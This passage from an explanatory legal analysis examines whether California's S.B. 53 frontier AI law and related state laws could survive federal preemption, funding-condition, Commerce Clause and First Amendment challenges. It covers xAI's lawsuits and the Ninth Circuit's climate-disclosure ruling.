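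When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from writing their own. A federal appeals court threw out that blanket ban in 2019, reasoning that the agency cannot preempt state laws in areas it has no authority to regulate. Preempting state AI laws would be harder for the FCC to defend, because model training is much further from its ordinary business than broadband is.

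The FTC has a broader statute, which bans deceptive practices in most of the economy. If a state ordered companies to deceive their customers, federal law would prevail because nobody could obey both. But the FTC has so far proposed only a policy statement, which is the agency's opinion of what its statute means. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and decide its meaning for themselves. S.B. 53 also gives the FTC very little to object to, because it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and on this point the state and the agency share an aim.

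### Conditions on federal money

Congress may pay states to adopt policies that it couldn't order them to adopt. In the leading case, from 1987, the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, but it set limits. Congress must state a condition clearly, the condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and the offer must not amount to compulsion. In 2012 the Court found compulsion for the first time, because Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, more than 10 percent of a typical state budget, if the state refused to expand the program.

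Cruz's 2025 broadband condition would have been an act of Congress, so a court would have gone straight to those limits. With Trump's version, a court would first have to decide whether Congress let the Commerce Department add the condition. Presidents have no spending power of their own. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on this ground that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that declined to help immigration agents.

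The administration's best argument comes from the 2021 statute that created the broadband program. The statute lists permitted uses for the money and lets the head of the NTIA, which runs the program, approve others that serve the program's goals. The power to approve a use perhaps includes the power to refuse one. The administration also argues that AI services need fast networks, so state rules that hold back AI undermine the networks too.

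California could reply that the program exists to connect homes without broadband, and that OpenAI's safety framework has no bearing on that purpose. It could add that states joined the program before anyone mentioned AI laws. In the Medicaid case, the Court also objected to surprising states with new conditions after they had accepted the money.

California's weakest argument would be that the threat to its funding amounts to compulsion. The program originally allotted the state about $1.9 billion, roughly 0.6 percent of one year's state budget, and only the leftover part of that sum is at risk. California can afford to refuse that amount, so the threat is easier to defend in court but also less likely to work.

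No state has had a good opportunity to test any of this. As of September, the NTIA had not said which state laws would disqualify anyone, and judges usually want to see an actual or imminent loss before they rule.

### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Judges have long read this power as limiting the states even when Congress does nothing, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may almost never discriminate against businesses from other states. A law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

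Challengers also used to argue that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control what happens in other states. The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs confined in very small pens. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices refused to treat a law as almost automatically invalid just because it has large practical effects outside the state.

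The justices divided over how to weigh burdens against benefits. Five of them thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but the producers lost 5 to 4 because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, didn't think judges could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. A challenger might therefore do better against a law that imposes a heavier burden and has a benefit that judges find easier to measure.

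The strongest argument is Frazier's point that a developer, unlike a pork producer, can't make a separate version for each state. That would have been a serious objection to S.B. 1047's ban on risky releases, but S.B. 53 doesn't require anyone to change a model. Nor does the law discriminate against out-of-state companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it most obviously covers, are in San Francisco. Its stated benefit is protecting people from mass casualties, which judges will take at least as seriously as animal welfare.

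S.B. 53 does have one weakness in its definition of a frontier developer, which doesn't mention California. Read literally, the act would make a Texas company publish a framework even if the company trained its model in Texas, used it only there and had no customers in California. The pork law in *Ross* applied only to meat sold in California, and the decision left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state.

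New York's RAISE Act covers only models with some link to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could make RAISE more likely than S.B. 53 to survive a Commerce Clause challenge. That is right, but it matters only for unusual companies. Every leading developer offers a chatbot in both states, so the limit exempts none of them and doesn't change a court's comparison of the law's burdens and benefits. California judges also generally presume that their legislature meant to regulate only conduct connected to the state, so they could read a limit into S.B. 53 without striking down any of it.

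The Justice Department doesn't appear to have made a Commerce Clause argument against a frontier law, though Trump's order told its task force to use such arguments. The argument would be awkward for the federal government because the power to regulate interstate commerce belongs to Congress, which can use it at any time by passing a statute.

### Compelled speech and California's training-data law

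The First Amendment stops governments from silencing people and also, in many cases, from making them speak. Companies have this protection too. How hard it is for a state to defend a disclosure law depends mainly on what kind of speech the law requires:

- For "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, the state usually needs only a reasonable justification, and the rule must not be unduly burdensome. The test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs.
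- For other commercial speech, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without restricting or compelling much more speech than it has to.
- For speech that isn't commercial, a law that dictates its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it seldom wins.

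xAI is trying to move AI disclosures into the last category. California's A.B. 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level" summary of the data they train their systems on, covering 12 topics such as its sources, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law reaches systems released since the start of 2022 and has no size threshold. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

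xAI sought a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. It argued that California's law was unconstitutional because it compelled xAI's speech, would take its property without compensation by making its trade secrets public, and was too vague to follow.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals." xAI appealed, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

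*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The law remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary that describes its sources in broad groups. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have taken part in the case.

xAI wants the court to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at least to speech that proposes a sale. Its best argument is that California's theory has no obvious stopping point. If a state may demand any fact that could help somebody compare products, it could demand almost anything a company knows. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on this at the hearing, asking where the power to demand information ends.

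California answers that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, and that people need them to judge a system's likely biases and limits. It also says xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, one of the law's supporters, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws can loosen that control.

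In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks xAI faces significant hurdles, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without apparent difficulty. But he warns that xAI's free-speech theory would call S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act into question if judges accepted it, along with disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the chance of an xAI victory was "probably pretty low," though the consequences could be enormous. A narrower loss could also hurt California. If the Ninth Circuit settles on intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, the state will have to justify each new disclosure law with evidence, and companies will have more reason to sue.

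xAI's other claims threaten S.B. 53 much less. A.B. 2013 applies to models that companies released before the law existed, when they may have reasonably expected to keep their training data secret. S.B. 53 gave companies notice, and it lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve. As for vagueness, neither law specifies how much detail is enough. But under S.B. 53 a developer writes the commitments it must follow, so it is in a poor position to complain that it can't understand them.

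### Colorado, Minnesota and the Justice Department

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, two months before the state's law on algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect. It complained that legislators had made no findings showing that the discrimination existed, and that the law imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements," according to News From The States. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, but Colorado replaced the law before any judge had ruled on it, so the episode set no precedent.

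The complaint about findings would be harder to make against S.B. 53, because California's legislators wrote some into the act.

In July xAI sued Minnesota over a law that forbids companies to let people use their software to "nudify" images. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000, and a company can be liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing. xAI says it already bans such images and that the law violates the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law. Judge Donovan Frank heard arguments the next day and said he would rule soon.

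Neither case involves catastrophic risk, and the department took no side on the Minnesota injunction, a cautious choice for an administration that had promised to fight state AI laws. In November 2026 the department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

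No company has rushed to challenge a frontier law, and none has had much reason to. xAI can satisfy S.B. 53 with a short, general framework, which costs far less than a lawsuit would. Anthropic supported the law, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it. A legal challenge is more likely if a state starts demanding detail that companies don't want to give.

### How a court would read S.B. 53's duty to publish

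The duty to publish a safety framework and transparency reports would probably survive challenges not based on the First Amendment. The December order doesn't release a developer from the duty, and no FCC or FTC statute clearly covers it. A funding condition could tempt California to stop enforcing the duty, but it would remain law. Under the Commerce Clause, a company with $500 million in revenue would struggle to show that the burden of publishing a document clearly exceeds the benefit to Californians. A company with no connection to California might escape the duty, however.

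The best guide to the free-speech question is a Ninth Circuit ruling in a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. Newsom signed the laws in 2023, and the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to block them (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). S.B. 253 makes large companies report the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later those of their suppliers and customers. S.B. 261 would make companies report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

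On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The majority treated these disclosures as commercial speech that works "like product warnings in capital markets," according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test might apply.

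The panel found that California would probably lose on the rest. The majority applied strict scrutiny to the reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those figures concern other people's conduct. It also applied strict scrutiny to the climate-risk reports, which would require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected to compelled "value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject." These findings are preliminary and could change at trial or on further appeal.

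S.B. 53 requires some documents that resemble the emissions figures and others that look more like the climate-risk reports.

| What a large developer must disclose | Closest match in the climate ruling | Likely result for S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's basic features and intended uses | A company's own emissions | Survives |
| Past incidents, reported to the state | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
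| Its safeguards, security and internal governance | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| Results of its risk assessments for a released model | Partly each | Uncertain |
| How it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe | Climate-risk reports | Most vulnerable |

A challenger would argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea, that many people in the industry think the fear is exaggerated, and that California makes companies describe their products in those terms. The challenger would also cite a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California from making online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those reports went to the state and not the public, so confidentiality alone wouldn't protect S.B. 53's requirement to submit summaries of internal-use risk from being blocked.

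California has a good reply, because S.B. 53 requires a company to say how it assesses risk, not whether it agrees that AI is dangerous. A developer may choose its own thresholds and report that its model falls below all of them. The decision in the 2024 case depended on companies having to judge whether other people's expression was harmful, while S.B. 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A warning that a model might help somebody make a nerve agent is also much closer to an ordinary product warning than a carbon figure is. On balance, the framework duty should survive, but a judge who saw it as forcing companies to give an opinion about the future could reasonably disagree.

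Evidence could decide the case. In the climate case, the judges upheld the emissions-reporting requirement partly because studies showed that companies cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. The court rejected California's claim that companies were misleading people about the climate, because the state hadn't documented it well enough. California has no evidence comparable to the emissions studies for frontier AI. It could still defend S.B. 53 as a way to inform the public, an interest the court also accepted in the climate case. But if it claims that publication makes models safer, it will have to show that publication changes what developers do, and the first year has produced little proof of that.

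If a judge struck down one part of S.B. 53, the rest would probably remain in force. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act contain severability clauses, which are meant to preserve whatever is still valid. The rules against false statements would be the safest, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same wording could be enforceable in one state and not in another until the Supreme Court ruled.

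The judges in the climate ruling listed regulating emissions directly as one of the less restrictive alternatives to requiring climate-risk reports. By the same reasoning, California could more easily defend a law under the First Amendment if it required a safeguard than if it made a company write about one, though developers might argue that a model's output is itself speech. Under the Commerce Clause, the safeguard requirement is harder to defend than the writing requirement, because it can change the product that customers in every other state receive.
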